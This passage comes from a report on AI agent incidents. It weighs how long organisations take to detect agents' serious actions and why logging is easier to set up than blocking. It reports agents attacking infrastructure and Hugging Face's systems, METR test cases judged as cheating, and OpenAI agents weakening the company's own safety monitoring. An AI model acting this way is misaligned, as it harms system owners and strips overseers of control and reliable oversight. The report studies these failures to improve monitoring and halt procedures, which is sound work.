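The known incidents are a poor sample. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that fields such as aviation have formal systems for reporting accidents and near-misses. An agent incident usually becomes known because someone happened to find it and chose to publish it. According to ITPro, the agent breaches now under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic may number in the tens of thousands. If that is even roughly right, the five incidents above can't establish a typical detection time.

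Even careful collections of incidents depend on what their editors find interesting. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, included 18 cases from its own tests in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Its staff chose them after a quick review of more than 100 solutions that they judged to be cheating.

Published cases leave out incidents that nobody noticed, so they probably make detection look faster than it is. The test conditions may make it look slower, because AISI and OpenAI had deliberately switched off some of the safeguards they or their suppliers normally use. OpenAI repeated its security test with the standing instructions and surrounding software of its public products, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also found that a second model reviewing risky tool calls would have flagged most of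 the dangerous actions in each run it tested. These are preliminary results from OpenAI's own experiments, but they are a good reason not to apply the July timeline directly to a company using a finished product.

Fewer dated cases come from ordinary use. *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a register kept by Oso, which sells access-control software, includes one at Meta. After an employee acted on an agent's advice, engineers without authorisation could access sensitive company and user data for nearly two hours. That is much shorter than the delays at OpenAI and Anthropic, but a single case is little evidence about other companies.

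Despite these problems, the examples show that an organisation can have detailed records of what its agents did and still take weeks to notice a serious action. A few clear examples are enough to establish this, even if they are unrepresentative. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied them and had little to gain from exaggerating their own delays. Both have more expertise in reading such records than almost any of their customers, so a company that only stores its agents' logs should not expect to notice serious actions sooner.

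The surveys add weaker support for a second conclusion, that most companies can't stop an agent automatically. The true share of companies that block out-of-scope actions would have to be more than four times the Cloud Security Alliance's figure to reach a majority. Sponsorship and loose wording could distort the figure considerably, but probably not by that much.

More monitoring would still help. METR found no case where an agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case it collected. This may not remain true, since OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's own safety monitoring.

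### Why recording is easier than stopping

Managers who judge a control by the complaints it produces will tend to prefer logging to blocking. A wrongful block can hold up a day's payments, and the people affected complain immediately. Logging interrupts nobody, and an attack that isn't blocked may cause no complaints for months.

AISI and OpenAI faced a similar problem in their tests, because they wanted to measure everything their models could do and blocking the models would have spoiled the measurement. AISI also gave its agents open internet access so they could download tools. It had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A company can make the same mistake when it replaces the model in an existing agent and keeps the old permissions.

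Blocking also requires somebody to decide in advance what the agent may not do. Anthropic hadn't ruled out form submissions, and AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid deceiving real people, because it thought models with safety training didn't need that instruction. A log records unexpected actions along with everything else, so people can decide later whether those actions were acceptable.

Some monitoring was in the wrong place. OpenAI already used models to read the reasoning of its internal coding agents, but it monitored research runs, like the one involved in the Hugging Face incident, less closely. It now aims to monitor all work in which a model has access to tools.

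Often nobody has clear authority to stop an agent. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had an alert and knew which test had caused it, but advised against stopping the run. They may have thought the behaviour was normal for a security test, in which agents are supposed to attack. After the incident, OpenAI promised to clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. Infosecurity Magazine recommends that companies name an owner for each part of agent security and test a procedure for halting an agent, revoking its credentials and cancelling its queued actions.

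Authority can also be split between organisations. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its systems, but only OpenAI could stop them, because they were running on its computers. OpenAI didn't know what the agents were doing, and they continued to attack its own systems for nearly a week after Hugging Face cut their access.

Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something serious. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Agents working at the rate of the Hugging Face attack could still take about 160 actions in that hour. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers the alert.
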